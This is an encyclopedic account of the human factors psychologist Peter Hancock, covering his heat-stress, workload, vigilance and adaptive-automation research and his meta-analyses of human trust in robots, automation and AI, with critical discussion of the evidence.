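# Peter A. Hancock: the career and research of a human factors psychologist

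## Education and early posts in England, Illinois, California and Minnesota, 1975–2001

Peter Adrian Hancock (born 1953) is a British-American human factors psychologist at the University of Central Florida in Orlando. On its page *Peter Hancock*, the university describes human stress in engineered systems as his best-known subject and also credits him with philosophical insight. Since 2001 he has worked a good deal on people's trust in machines, and more recently on autonomous systems and artificial general intelligence. He has twice been president of the Human Factors and Ergonomics Society (HFES), the main professional society of his field in the United States.

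Human factors, also called ergonomics, is the science of fitting tools, tasks and systems to the people who use them. In a *Preface* for HFES, Hancock describes its early members as wanting to match technology to humans "rather than the other way around". The American branch of the field began in the Second World War, when researchers looked for ways to train pilots quickly.

The cockpit is still a good example of what the work involves. A pilot has to hold the aircraft on course, keep the fuel balanced between tanks and watch a panel of gauges for any that drift out of range. Mental workload is how much of the pilot's limited mental capacity these jobs take up. Watching the gauges requires vigilance, which is sustained attention to a display for rare events, and people tend to get worse at it the longer they watch. An autopilot that holds the course is an example of automation, in which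 a machine carries out a fixed function that a person used to perform. A human factors researcher wants to know how accurately the autopilot flies, as an engineer might, but also what the pilot does with the spare attention and how well the pilot flies just after taking back control.

### From teaching to human factors

Hancock first trained as a teacher. His *Curriculum Vitae* lists a Certificate of Education from Loughborough in England (1975) and an honors B.Ed. in anatomy and physiology (1976). He then taught for a year at Haileybury, a school in Hertford, before returning to Loughborough for an M.Sc. in human biology (1978). Loughborough awarded him a D.Sc. in human-machine systems in 2001.

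Hancock came across ergonomics through students in a neighboring group, nicknamed the "Ergonomes", and he recalls in HFES's *Fellow Profile* that he often found their work at least as interesting as his own. At the University of Illinois, where he was a research assistant in a motor behavior laboratory from 1979, his advisor told him to take the most interesting courses available. He found some of these in psychology, with teachers such as Stanley Roscoe and Christopher Wickens, and drifted into human factors through their graduate students. (Roscoe was a former president of HFES, and one of the students, Dan Fisk, would hold the office three years before Hancock did.) He later told a student reporter, Hyland, in *Prof explores*, that he wanted to do applied work but that "engineering and design can't be atheoretical", so he looked for a field that combined theory and application.

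Hancock received his Ph.D. in physical education in 1983 for work on the sense of time, supervised by Karl Newell, who studied the control of movement. In the 1930s Hudson Hoagland had proposed that people's perception of short intervals depends on a single process in the nervous system, a kind of chemical clock. Because chemical reactions speed up with heat, warming the head should speed up the clock, and judged time should change linearly with temperature. Hancock (1984) explains in *An Endogenous Metric for the Control of Perception of Brief Temporal Intervals* that later experimenters found a general trend of this kind, but that individuals differed so much that the simple clock seemed untenable.

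For his thesis, *An Endogenous Metric for the Perception of Short Temporal Intervals* (1983), Hancock had twelve men produce intervals of 1, 11 and 41 seconds while cut off from sound and sight. Each man was tested in four conditions: without a helmet, with a heating helmet switched off, and with the helmet raising the temperature deep in the ear canal by 0.5°C or by 1.0°C. The intervals were significantly shorter with the 1.0°C rise than in the other three conditions. This pattern held for every man, without the individual differences that had troubled earlier researchers. However, the 0.5°C rise did not produce half the change, which counted against the simple clock.

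Two levels of heating in twelve people are weak evidence for a curve. The companion experiment, in which another twelve men wore a water-cooled helmet, was less clear because merely wearing the helmet seemed to affect their timing, and Hancock could not fully separate this effect from that of the mild cooling. He concluded that some temperature-sensitive internal mechanism governs short-term timing, but not a clock whose speed changes linearly with temperature.

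### Southern California, 1983–1989

Hancock's first faculty post was as assistant professor of safety science at the University of Southern California's Institute of Safety and Systems Management. He had begun studying the effects of heat on mental performance at Illinois, and in California he also worked on mental workload and, by 1989, on vigilance. His early funding was small and came from varied sources. A union of Air New Zealand cabin crew gave him $250 to study fatigue from crossing time zones, Pacific Bell paid for a study of office workstations, and Honda and motorcycle safety groups paid for work on why drivers fail to see motorcycles.

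NASA provided steadier funding, with four grants between 1985 and 1989, totaling about $194,000, for research on time and mental workload. The last grant dealt with how people reschedule their work as its demands change. Hancock was also starting to think about machines that could do some of the rescheduling. He and Mark Chignell wrote a chapter on adaptive control for *Human Factors Psychology*, a volume Hancock edited in 1987, and adaptive control became one of the main lines of research at his next laboratory.

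### The Minnesota laboratory, 1989–2001

In 1989 the University of Minnesota recruited Hancock to its kinesiology division, where he founded the Human Factors Research Laboratory. Research on transportation and "intelligent" vehicles was booming at the time, according to the *About* page of the laboratory's present-day successor, the Human Factors Safety Laboratory, and simulators were becoming practical for a university to run. Hancock counts 80 Minnesota grants and contracts worth $7.4 million, many of them from the state's transportation department and the university's own transportation center. He became a full professor in 1996. In 1997–1998 he was also deputy director of the Liberty Mutual Research Center for Safety and Health in Hopkinton, Massachusetts.

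Much of the early effort went into making the simulated road realistic. In *Minnesota Intelligent Driving Environment Research (MINDER) Program* (1994), Hancock described a simulated stretch of Interstate 35W leading toward downtown Minneapolis. A computer took input from the steering wheel, accelerator and brake of a 1990 Honda Accord, calculated the car's motion, and redrew the scene, usually 30 times a second. Because it could draw only 2,000 polygons a second, the programmers left out details too distant for a driver to make out. Other software calculated how far the driver strayed from the center line, so that researchers could see, for instance, whether a new in-car display made people drift in their lane.

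The team then drove the freeway in the same model of car to compare the real view with the simulation. The simulated road was straight, without the curves and hills of I-35W, and carried far fewer vehicles than the freeway does even at quiet times. Hancock reported that the equipment could produce only a "rudimentary similarity" to the real scene, and the laboratory used this result to argue for better hardware.

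By 1997 the laboratory had an Acura Integra with a computer in place of its engine. A reporter for the Minnesota Daily noted in *Slowing drivers dizzy task* (1997) that the researchers kept a trash can by the driver's door for people who felt sick. They were testing whether the look of a road could change drivers' speed without a new rule or sign. Closely spaced vertical stripes on a tunnel wall made drivers feel they were going too fast, and widely spaced ones made them feel they were going too slowly. John Carmody, who led the project, hoped to get a similar effect from trees planted near the road into a town. The laboratory was preparing a trial on Highway 61 along Lake Superior.

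Hancock also regularly studied older drivers. He had grants to study where they make mistakes, how well they can read road signs, how cataracts affect driving, and whether vision-enhancement systems help at night. The state also paid for a study of rear-end collision warnings, and one of his master's students wrote a thesis in 1995 on age and responses to such warnings.

Collisions are difficult to study because people told to expect one no longer drive normally. The laboratory therefore put two drivers in separate simulators on the same virtual road. In *On Monday, I Am an Optimist*, Hancock (1999) described how hard it was to steer such a pair into a near-accident when they were told only to "drive safely".

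Northwest Aerospace Training Corporation, an airline training company, provided $500,000 for a flight simulation facility. The two largest awards on the Minnesota list, totaling nearly $1.3 million, came from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) for research on shared decision-making in the national airspace. Hancock held the second jointly with Kip Smith, and the two also received a smaller grant to study pilots' decisions under "free flight", a proposal to let crews choose more of their own routes instead of following controllers' instructions. Hancock writes in his *Biography* that he received the FAA's first research grant, as opposed to a contract.

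### Adaptive automation in the cockpit

The Navy's air development center at Warminster, Pennsylvania, paid $150,000 for work on when a machine should take over part of a pilot's job. Designers had traditionally compared what people and machines do well and then divided the tasks permanently, which is reasonable as long as the demands stay fairly steady. Adaptive automation instead moves tasks between pilot and machine during the flight, according to the pilot's state or load.

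Something has to trigger the move. Scallen, Hancock and Duley (1995), in *Pilot performance and preference for short cycles of automation in adaptive function allocation*, considered four possibilities:

- Events outside the aircraft, such as an unidentified object. Designers would have to anticipate nearly everything a pilot might meet.
- The state of the aircraft. Some fly-by-wire aircraft already prevent the pilot from causing a stall, but "safe limits" are hard to define for a fighter whose missions are unsafe by nature.
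- The pilot's performance. A combat pilot is there largely to handle the unexpected, and nobody can write down in advance what good flying would be in every such case.
- A combination of the pilot's performance and physical or mental state with the condition of the aircraft, and perhaps of the mission. This was the option they favored.

They also saw how their favored option could go wrong. Suppose the pilot's load crosses the threshold and the machine takes over steering. If the load drops within seconds, the machine hands steering back, but resuming it is hard work and pushes the load over the threshold again. Control could then switch back and forth until the pilot turned the system off. Earlier studies had rarely included periods of automation shorter than ten minutes, so there was little evidence on how pilots would cope.

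The experiment used six qualified pilots who averaged about 3,700 flying hours. In a mock cockpit, they did three tasks at once: using a stick to keep a moving cursor on a target, keeping two fuel tanks at a set level, and resetting lights and gauges that went out of range. Only the first task, tracking, was automated. It switched between automatic and manual control every 15, 30 or 60 seconds, at three levels of difficulty, so each pilot completed nine five-minute sessions. The automation failed early in one out of ten automated periods, to keep the pilots watching.

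Tracking was most accurate with the 15-second cycle and significantly worse with the 60-second one, although the team had expected rapid switching to be disruptive. Performance on the fuel and monitoring tasks did not differ. The pilots reported more time pressure and mental effort on the short cycle, and Scallen and colleagues took this to mean that it improved tracking but made the pilots work harder. That reading is plausible, but the workload differences fell just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.06 and 0.08).

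At least part of the result also has a simpler explanation. Manual periods were always as long as automatic ones, so a pilot on the 15-second cycle never had to track by hand for more than 15 seconds at a time. When the researchers compared only the first 15 seconds after each return to manual control, cycle length made no difference to tracking. Errors apparently built up later in the longer manual periods. This makes it hard to attribute the result to the short periods of automation rather than the short periods of manual work.

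Fuel management also tended to suffer in the first seconds after a hand-back when the tracking was difficult, though this effect too was only marginally significant. Three of the five pilots who completed the debriefing said they could not track at their best immediately after taking over. The paper's abstract ends with the claim that excessively short cycles are disruptive, which fits the pilots' reports better than it fits the main tracking result. The practical advice for designers was to set a minimum time between switches to damp any oscillation.

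The switching in the 1995 experiment followed a fixed schedule, so the experiment tested a side effect of adaptive automation rather than an adaptive system. In *Implementing Adaptive Function Allocation*, Scallen and Hancock (2001) tested an adaptive system triggered by a combination of the operator's performance and the state of the mission. Pilots' tracking normally gets worse when a surface target first appears, and the system offset this decline. Monitoring also improved, although the system never took over that task. However, tracking became more erratic when the system took over only part of the tracking task.

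Hancock later viewed cycling less favorably. In *Task partitioning effects in semi automated human machine system performance* (2014), he called it a "problematic long-term strategy" because of the burden each hand-over places on the operator.

### The 1997 *Essays* and the first HFES presidency

Tom Smith, a colleague at the laboratory, told Hyland that Hancock had always been more interested in writing about human factors than in conventional experiments. *Essays on the Future of Human-Machine Systems* (1997) was the main product of that interest in the Minnesota years. Hancock explained its central claim to Hyland: technology is the most powerful influence on people's futures, so they need to learn how to control it. He expected access to technology to divide society much as wealth and physical power had, strengthening some people and disenfranchising others, and he looked to past adaptations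 for lessons. The argument rests on historical analogy, and the simulator work could not confirm it. But it gave human factors researchers a larger job than improving displays, because they would also have to ask what a machine is for.

In *On The Future of Work*, Hancock (1997) applied this way of thinking to employment. People in ergonomics often remarked that work had shifted from the physical to the mental. Hancock argued that this shift changed only the kind of demand placed on the worker, and that the concept of work itself had to change.

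Hancock's first term as HFES president followed soon after. HFES dates it to 1999–2000, while his CV lists only 2000. His columns in the society's bulletin are consistent with the longer span, as one appeared in November 1999 and his farewell in June 2000. Hyland put the society's membership at 6,000 to 7,000 around the time of Hancock's election. He served a second term in 2020–2021.

The columns brought the theme of the *Essays* to this professional audience. In *Is Truth Soluble in Politics*, Hancock (2000) repeated the old line that a philosopher's job is to change the world, not just study it, and told his colleagues that their work should not end with a book or journal article. He was apparently just as bullish in his presidential address. His predecessor, David Woods, had complained that human factors people were always cleaning up after the parade. Hancock replied that it was their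 parade and they belonged at the front of it. His successor, Howell, used the metaphor again in *The Human Factors-Ergonomics Parade*, but thought that neither of them had explained what the parade was about.

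## Research on stress, workload and vigilance, from 1981

### Heat and the limits of mental work

Hancock's first papers on heat, from his graduate years at Illinois, questioned an official safety limit. A researcher named Wing had summarized 15 studies of mental work in hot conditions and drawn a curve showing how long people could work at each temperature before their performance suffered. The National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health, the federal agency that recommends workplace standards, adopted the curve as the limit for sedentary jobs that require continuous, unimpaired mental performance.

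In *Heat Stress Impairment of Mental Performance*, Hancock (1981) reinterpreted the early studies that seemed to support Wing's limit for mental work in the heat. Newer data suggested to him that people can keep thinking well until the heat is close to what their bodies can tolerate, which would put the limit above Wing's curve.

Hancock (1982), in *Task Categorization and the Limits of Human Performance in Extreme Heat*, distinguished mental tasks, tracking tasks and two tasks done at once. He expected performance on all three to fall above an effective temperature of 85°F (29.4°C). Effective temperature is an index that combines air temperature, humidity and air movement. Above 85°F the body gains heat faster than it can shed it, so its core temperature keeps rising. Performance declines earlier on tasks that call for more complex responses, and Hancock linked the threshold for each kind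 of task to a particular rise in deep body temperature. He thought skill was probably the best protection against these declines.

In *Sustained Attention Under Thermal Stress*, Hancock (1986) reviewed old and new experiments and concluded that heat impairs vigilance too. Vigilance gets worse as heat upsets the body's temperature balance, he found, and breaks down markedly once deep body temperature measurably changes. Researchers had believed that people kept watch better when they were somewhat too warm.

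Two decades later, Hancock checked the 85°F threshold with a meta-analysis, which pools the results of many studies. Hancock, Ross and Szalma (2007), in *A Meta-Analysis of Performance Response Under Thermal Stressors*, found 291 references but could use only 49 publications, mostly because the others reported too little data. Performance in the heat was on average 0.29 standard deviations worse than at room temperature. The table gives the effects above and below the threshold; negative numbers mean worse performance.

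| Heat studies pooled by Hancock and colleagues | Below 85°F | Above 85°F |
|---|---|---|
| All tasks | −0.27 | −0.25 |
| All tasks, without outlying studies | −0.17 | −0.36 |
| Cognitive tasks | −0.34 | −0.01 |
| Motor tasks | +0.01 | −0.32 |

The results for motor tasks fit the 85°F threshold well. The results for cognitive tasks are the reverse of what Hancock proposed in 1982, with a loss below 85°F and essentially none above it. Leaving out the outlying studies widens this gap. Hancock and colleagues took the contrast between motor and cognitive tasks as apparent confirmation that 85°F matters. That seems generous, since the original claim was that mental performance would also fall above that temperature.

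They had also expected long exposures to the greatest heat to do the most harm. Instead, exposures above 85°F had an average effect of −0.29 when they lasted less than two hours and −0.03 when they lasted longer. People may have become used to the heat, but the team could not check this because too few studies had deliberately acclimatized their participants.

### *Human Mental Workload* and the NASA-TLX

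Researchers have no instrument that measures mental workload the way a thermometer measures heat. In 1988 Hancock and Najmedin Meshkati, a colleague at the University of Southern California, edited *Human Mental Workload*, a volume on how to define and measure it. In its best-known chapter, Sandra Hart of NASA's Ames Research Center and Lowell Staveland introduced a questionnaire called the NASA Task Load Index (NASA-TLX).

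Hart and Staveland drew on 16 experiments, ranging from simple mental tasks to flight simulation, in which people had rated ten aspects of their workload. They reduced these to six scales: mental demand, physical demand, time pressure, effort, frustration, and how poorly the person thinks the task went. After doing a task, a person rates it on each scale from 0 to 100. For each of the 15 possible pairs of scales, the person also picks the one that contributed more to the workload. Each scale's weight is the number of times the person picks it.

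Suppose a pilot rates mental demand at 80, time pressure at 70, effort at 60, frustration at 40, poor performance at 30 and physical demand at 10, and picks them five, four, three, two, one and zero times, respectively. Multiplying each rating by the number of times the pilot picked that factor, adding the results and dividing by 15 gives a workload of about 65. A plain average of the six ratings would be 48, because it counts the light physical work as much as the heavy mental work. Many researchers now use the plain average anyway because it saves time.

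The index measures how much workload people feel, which can differ from how well they perform, as it apparently did for the Minnesota pilots on the short automation cycle.

### The 1989 model of stress

For much of the twentieth century, psychologists described the effect of stress on performance as an inverted U, in which people are sluggish under too little stress, overwhelmed by too much, and perform best at a single point in between. The idea goes back to Robert Yerkes and John Dodson's 1908 experiments on how mice learn to tell things apart, and Donald Hebb revived it in 1955. It is hard to refute because, if stress harms performance when it should help, a defender can always say that the task was more complex than it looked, so the peak was elsewhere.

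Hancock and Joel Warm, a leading vigilance researcher at the University of Cincinnati, proposed a different curve in *A Dynamic Model of Stress and Sustained Attention* (1989). They considered the task itself the main source of cognitive stress. Someone watching a radar screen in a hot cabin has to cope with the heat, but the more immediate burden is having to keep watching the screen. How much stress a task causes depends on how fast information arrives and how it is organized.

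The model's other main idea is that people adapt. They can absorb a good deal of stress with little loss of performance, until their means of compensating run out. Hancock and Warm drew this as a set of nested zones, with the least stressful conditions in the middle. As the cabin heats up, the radar operator would pass through them in this order:

- **Comfort.** The operator adjusts easily and hardly notices the conditions. At the edge of this zone the operator starts to feel uncomfortable but still performs about as well.
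- **Psychological adaptation.** The operator now works to keep up performance, for example by concentrating on the most important parts of the screen and ignoring the rest. At the edge of this zone, coping with the stress takes up attention that the task needs, and performance drops sharply.
- **Physiological adaptation.** Sweating and other bodily responses still keep the operator's temperature within safe limits. At the edge of this zone they fail too, and the operator is in physical danger.

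The same zones apply as stimulation decreases, because too little stimulation is also stressful. A graph of performance therefore has a long, flat top with a steep drop at each end, a shape Hancock and Warm called the extended U.

If performance follows the inverted U, a supervisor should see it decline gradually as conditions get worse. Under the extended U, an operator can seem fine until shortly before failing, so average performance gives little warning. Hancock and Warm expected performance to become more erratic near an edge, which makes variability a better warning sign. Because the mind fails before the body, a drop in mental performance could also warn of physical danger.

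HFES included the paper in a 2008 collection of thirty classic contributions to the field. Hancock's page for the paper lists it as the ninth-ranked in the history of the journal *Human Factors*.

### Testing the model

From 2001 to 2006, Hancock directed a $5 million research program on stress, workload and performance for the United States Army. According to *Peter A. Hancock, D.Sc., Ph.D*, a profile by FABBS, a federation of behavioral science societies, this was the Army's first behavioral science award under the Multidisciplinary University Research Initiative, which funds large defense research projects at universities. Hancock and James Szalma, a colleague at the University of Central Florida, edited *Performance Under Stress* (2008). Szalma's chapter in the book, *Individual Differences in Stress Reaction* (2008), examines how people differ in their responses to stress.

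Hancock and Szalma also tested the model against decades of experiments by other researchers. In one such test, the heat meta-analysis, Hancock and colleagues concluded that performance was fairly stable over much of the tolerable range and fell sharply at the extremes. This fits the extended U and contradicts the idea of a single best point.

The averages support this less clearly than the conclusion implies. In the hottest studies, above 95.4°F, the average effect was −0.39, almost the same as the −0.40 between 85°F and 95.4°F. The largest average loss, −0.97, was in the mildest heat, but two of the five studies in that range accounted for most of it, and the other three found almost no effect. A 1950 study at 185.6°F found a large improvement.

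Disagreement among the studies rose steeply with temperature. The variance of their results was 0.11 just below 85°F, 0.21 just above it, and 1.82 in the hottest range. Hancock and colleagues saw this as the instability the model predicts near an edge, but acknowledged that variation between studies is not the same as variation in a person's performance. The hottest group's results would also probably vary more under any theory, because that group covers temperatures from about 96°F to 186°F, while the group below it spans only about ten degrees.

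The second large test, *Noise Effects on Human Performance* (Szalma and Hancock, 2011), pooled 797 effects from 242 studies. The effect of noise depended mainly on the kind of noise, whether it was continuous or intermittent, and the task. Older theories held that noise works by raising arousal or by masking useful sounds, and the evidence for both was mixed. Szalma and Hancock found that the 1989 model fit best overall.

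Smith objected in 2012 that Szalma and Hancock had left out some areas of research, that their comparisons of different conditions had conceptual problems, and that meta-analysis could not support such firm conclusions. In *What's All The Noise* (2012), Szalma and Hancock called these observations "pertinent" and answered each one.

Some evidence from outside the group fits the idea of compensation. In a 2015 experiment, Berg and colleagues found that heat did not impair people's thinking, but they felt more mentally loaded and distracted, as one would expect if they were working harder to keep up their performance.

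The main weakness of the 1989 model is that its edges move with the task. Unless researchers can say beforehand where an edge lies, they can explain almost any result by placing people on one side of it or the other. Hancock had much the same complaint about the inverted U. The 85°F threshold was a rare prediction made in advance, and it held for motor tasks but not for cognitive ones. Fourteen years after the model, *Effects of heat stress on cognitive performance* (2003), a review Hancock wrote with Ioannis Vasmatzidis, listed "the absence of a concise theory" among the reasons the findings on heat were so hard to organize.

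### Events that are partly signals

Vigilance researchers commonly score their experiments with signal detection theory. On each trial a signal is either present or absent, and the observer answers yes or no. The four possible outcomes are a hit, a miss, a false alarm (a yes when there is no signal) and a correct rejection (a no when there is none). Researchers can use the rates of hits and false alarms to calculate how well the observer tells signals from noise, separately from how readily the observer says yes. This matters because an observer who reports fewer signals late in a watch may have become worse at detecting them, or just more reluctant to report them.

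Outside the laboratory, it is often unclear what counts as a signal. For low-altitude cruising flight, American rules treat two aircraft as in conflict when they come within 5 nautical miles horizontally and 1,000 feet vertically. But a controller with many planes climbing and descending may want to act when two are still 8 miles apart, and may not be concerned about two in level flight 6 miles apart. Standard scoring would count a warning at 5.1 miles as a false alarm, the same as a warning at 50 miles.

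In *Fuzzy Signal Detection Theory* (2000), Parasuraman, Masalonis and Hancock applied fuzzy logic, in which something can belong to a category to a degree, to signal detection. They gave each event a signal strength, *s*, between 0 and 1. In their air traffic example, a collision has a strength of 1, a separation of 5 miles has 0.9, 10 miles has 0.5, and about 20 miles has 0. The observer's response, *r*, also runs from 0 to 1, and might be their confidence that a conflict is coming. A single event can then be partly a hit and partly another outcome, such as a miss.

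Suppose the signal strength is 0.7 and the observer responds at 0.9:

| Outcome | Formula | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Hit | the smaller of *s* and *r* | 0.7 |
| Miss | *s* − *r*, or 0 if that is negative | 0 |
| False alarm | *r* − *s*, or 0 if that is negative | 0.2 |
| Correct rejection | the smaller of 1 − *s* and 1 − *r* | 0.1 |

The event is mostly a hit, but it is also a false alarm to the degree of 0.2, because the observer responded that much more strongly than the event warranted. The four values always add up to 1, and if *s* and *r* can only be 0 or 1, the formulas give the same results as the standard theory.

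A researcher calculates the hit rate by dividing the total hits over all trials by the total signal strength, and the false alarm rate by dividing the total false alarms by the total of 1 − *s*. If the same observer next sees a weak event of 0.2 and responds at 0.1, that trial adds 0.1 to the hits and nothing to the false alarms. Over the two trials, the hit rate is 0.8 ÷ 0.9, or about 0.89, and the false alarm rate is 0.2 ÷ 1.1, or about 0.18. The researcher can then use these rates to calculate the observer's sensitivity and readiness to say yes.

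The numbers are hard to choose. Someone has to decide that 10 miles counts as 0.5 and that 0.5 is the right response to it. Parasuraman and colleagues accepted that these choices are partly subjective, but pointed out that the standard theory also needs a cutoff, which can be just as arbitrary. They advised researchers who doubt their scales to compare observers within one system and to be careful about comparing different systems.

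The paper won the Jerome H. Ely Award, HFES's award for the best article of the year in *Human Factors*. *A Signal Improvement to Signal Detection Analysis* (Szalma and Hancock, 2013) later extended the method to the curves that plot hits against false alarms as an observer becomes more willing to say yes.

### Is the vigilance decrement a product of design?

In the 1940s, Norman Mackworth had people watch a pointer move around a blank clock face for two hours and report the occasional double jump. They missed more jumps as the session went on. This decline is called the vigilance decrement, and researchers still disagree about its cause.

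The most popular explanation, which Warm did much to develop, is that sustained attention uses up limited mental resources faster than people can replace them. Several findings support it. People rate the workload of keeping watch as high on the NASA-TLX, although they seem to do very little. The decrement tends to be worse when events come quickly and the observer has to compare each one with a remembered standard. Blood flow in the brain declines along with detection, but it stays steady in people who look at the same display without having to report anything.

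However, nobody has found a way to measure the supposed resource directly. *A Computational Cognitive Model of the Vigilance Decrement* (2025), a paper in the HFES proceedings, calls the resource account "at best a qualitative and vague model" and notes that the field still has no clear theory of the decrement.

*In Search of Vigilance* (Hancock, 2013) describes the vigilance decrement as a form of "iatrogenic disease", an illness caused by treatment. In a vigilance task, somebody other than the observer decides what counts as a signal and insists that the observer keep looking for it. Hancock thought this outside pressure helped explain why long watches are stressful. He held the designers of displays and work systems responsible for missed signals, rather than the operators, and argued that good design should remove the need for such enforced monitoring.

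The blood-flow findings give Hancock some support, since looking at a display apparently does no harm unless it is an assigned task. So do many older experiments in which the decrement changed with the strength and frequency of the signals, rest breaks, and feedback on results, all of which a designer can control. But a resource theorist would expect most of these effects too. The effect of motivation is harder for Hancock to explain, because if the decrement came mainly from having to do someone else's tedious task, people who really wanted to do well should largely avoid it, yet motivation often fails to prevent it.

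The two views are also closer than they look. Szalma and Hancock described the 1989 model as a "mental-resource-based explanation" when they applied it to noise. People may well have a limited capacity for sustained attention, while designers keep creating jobs that exceed it. The resource theory would then explain how attention fails, and Hancock's argument would be about who should prevent the failure.

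Automation makes that question more pressing because when a machine takes over a task, a person often has to watch it. In *On The Nature Of Vigilance*, Hancock (2017) concluded that vigilance is "alive and growing in importance" for this reason. In *Driver Vigilance in Automated Vehicles* (2018), for example, people who monitored the road from a simulated self-driving car missed more hazards as the drive went on.

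## At the University of Central Florida since 2001: trust in machines, books and honours

Hancock moved to the University of Central Florida (UCF) in 2001 as Provost Distinguished Research Professor, and belongs to the psychology department and the Institute for Simulation and Training. Since then he has directed a laboratory called Minds in Technology, Machines in Thought (MIT²). He also lists appointments in civil engineering from 2002 and industrial engineering from 2010.

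By 2021 he had won 175 grants and contracts worth $21.6 million over his career, including $13.5 million since moving to UCF, according to the university's *6 Trustee Chairs Named for 2021-2026*. The Army's $5 million program on stress would account for more than a third of the $13.5 million. The laboratory supported the work of more than 60 researchers, and some of its former students had joined the faculty at MIT, Virginia Tech and Georgia Tech or taken jobs at Microsoft and NASA.

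UCF named Hancock a Pegasus Professor in 2009, the sixteenth person to receive the title, which UCF (2026) describes as its highest honor. Under the current rules in UCF's *Pegasus Professor Award*, candidates need five years as a tenured professor there and a strong record in teaching, research and service. Winners receive $5,000 and a statue of Pegasus.

The Trustee Chair, which Hancock has held since 2012, comes with more money. John Hitt, then the university's president, created these chairs in 2003 to help UCF keep and recruit prominent faculty. Each appointment lasts five years and carries $50,000 a year, of which the holder can take up to $25,000 as salary. Holders can reapply, and Hancock's latest announced term runs from 2021 to 2026.

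He has not retired. UCF's *Faculty in Human Factors and Cognitive Psychology* lists him as a current professor with all three titles, and his CV still showed the posts as current in September 2026.

### What makes people trust a machine?

People's trust in an automated system partly determines how closely they watch it. Trust in automation is a person's willingness to rely on a machine when something is at stake. Suppose a soldier sends a robot to search a building for explosives. If the soldier trusts the robot too little, they will search the rooms again in person and face the danger the robot was sent to spare them. With too much trust, they may walk into a room that the robot wrongly reported as clear. Researchers call trust well calibrated when it matches what the machine can do.

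Earlier reviews of trust in robots had described the research without putting numbers on it. Hancock, Billings and colleagues (2011), in *A Meta-Analysis of Factors Affecting Trust in Human-Robot Interaction*, pooled the results and sorted the possible influences on trust into three groups:

- **The robot.** This group includes its performance, such as how reliable and predictable it is, and its other attributes, such as its appearance and how close it is to the user.
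- **The person.** Training and expertise belong here, along with personality and a general tendency to trust.
- **The setting.** Examples are the difficulty of the task and communication within the team.

The team found 29 studies but could use only 10 for the analysis of correlations and 11 for the analysis of experiments. In a correlational study, researchers might test whether people who rate a robot as more reliable also trust it more. In an experiment, they might give one group a reliable robot and another an unreliable one, then compare the groups' trust in their robots.

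Five years later, Schaefer, Chen, Hancock and colleagues (2016) extended the method to automation in general in *A Meta-Analysis of Factors Influencing the Development of Trust in Automation*. The table compares the two analyses.

| | Robots (2011) | Automation (2016) |
|---|---|---|
| Correlational studies | 10, with 69 effects | 16, with 63 effects |
| Experimental studies | 11, with 47 effects | 30, with 164 effects |
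| Average correlation with trust | +0.26 | +0.34 |
| Average difference in experiments, in standard deviations | +0.71 | +0.48 |

A correlation of 0.26 is modest, because a factor correlated that strongly with trust would account for about 7% of the variation in it. In the robot experiments, a difference of 0.71 standard deviations means that the average person in the higher-trust condition trusted the robot more than about 76% of the people in the other condition did.

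In the 2011 analysis, the robot affected trust most, especially through how well it performed. The setting had a moderate influence, and there was little evidence that the person mattered. Hancock and colleagues concluded that designers could correct badly calibrated trust by changing the robot. This fits Hancock's view of vigilance, in which he also held designers responsible for what operators do. But the analysis had too few usable studies to show much about whether differences between people affect trust.

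The automation results partly support this. In the correlational studies, characteristics of the machine were much more closely related to trust than characteristics of the person (+0.41 against +0.16). In the experiments, however, the two had almost the same effect (+0.53 against +0.49). This may be because experimenters can change people quite a lot, for instance by training them, while correlational studies often measure traits such as age that may matter less. Schaefer and colleagues had too few studies of the setting to calculate its effect.

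In 2021, Hancock and a partly different team updated the robot analysis in *Evolving Trust in Robots*. They kept the three groups of factors and found significant influences on trust in each, including the one concerning the person. The early finding that trust depends mainly on the robot therefore seems partly to reflect what researchers had studied by 2011.

The third main analysis, *Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (2023), by Kaplan, Hancock and colleagues, pooled data from 65 articles on chatbots, robots, automated vehicles and algorithms with no physical form. Characteristics of the person, the AI and the context all predicted trust. Significant influences included the AI's reliability and its anthropomorphism, meaning how humanlike it seems.

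So some of the influences on trust had nothing to do with how well the AI performed. Kaplan and colleagues suggested that designers could use the findings to raise or lower trust as needed. Raising trust would help if people were ignoring a good system, but a company could use the same findings to make people trust a bad one, since adding a friendly face is usually cheaper than making the system reliable.

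### How much the averages can tell

The overall averages in these analyses are hard to interpret because they combine different kinds of changes to the robot, such as making it more reliable and altering its appearance. These changes are unlikely to affect trust equally, so the average depends on which ones researchers happened to test.

The table shows a sign of this problem. Converted to the same scale as the experimental results, the 2011 figure for the correlations is roughly 0.54, lower than the 0.71 from experiments. For 2016 the order is reversed, with about 0.72 for the correlations and 0.48 for the experiments. People's trust seems unlikely to work differently in the two cases. More probably, the pools contained different mixtures of factors.

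The number of effects also makes the evidence look stronger than it is. The 69 correlations for robots came from only 10 studies, about seven per study. Results from the same participants and the same robot tend to be similar, so seven of them provide less evidence than seven independent results.

*Trust in automation*, a review by another group, compared 127 studies reported between January 2002 and June 2013 without averaging their results. It distinguished three layers of trust. Dispositional trust is a person's lasting tendency to trust machines, situational trust depends on the circumstances, and learned trust comes from experience with the system. Learned trust is hard to place in one of Hancock's three groups, because it depends on both how the machine has performed and how the person has interpreted that performance. It also changes over time, which a single average cannot show.

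Another difficulty is that participants in an experiment may have little to lose. *A Meta-Analysis of Vulnerability and Trust in Human-Robot Interaction* notes that researchers often define trust as making oneself vulnerable to another party, but then overlook the vulnerability. A student who rates a simulated robot as trustworthy on a questionnaire has risked nothing, whereas the soldier outside the building has to decide whether to go in. The pooled results probably show more about what makes people report trust than about when they will risk their safety on a machine.

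Still, the analyses gave designers a shared list of things to check and showed where research was missing. UCF calls Hancock's papers on trust the standard references in the area.

### Books on purpose and deception

The trust studies were about what makes people rely on a machine. In *Mind, Machine and Morality* (2009), Hancock returned to the question of what the machine is for, which he had raised in the 1997 *Essays*. He argued that nobody is really deciding this. Inventors are absorbed in their own inventions, and political leaders know just enough about technology to react to it, so neither group sets an overall direction. He also rejected the idea that science should stay out of politics and morality. In his view, how a machine works cannot be separated from what it is meant to achieve, so the people who study how it works also have to address its purpose.

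Hancock's diagnosis is more convincing than the task he assigns to human factors researchers. They often join a project after someone else has chosen its purpose and paid for it, and his own laboratory relied heavily on military and government money. They can say that a purpose is bad, but it is less clear what would give them the authority to change it. An economist might also object that buyers and regulators do steer technology, even if no single person plans the result.

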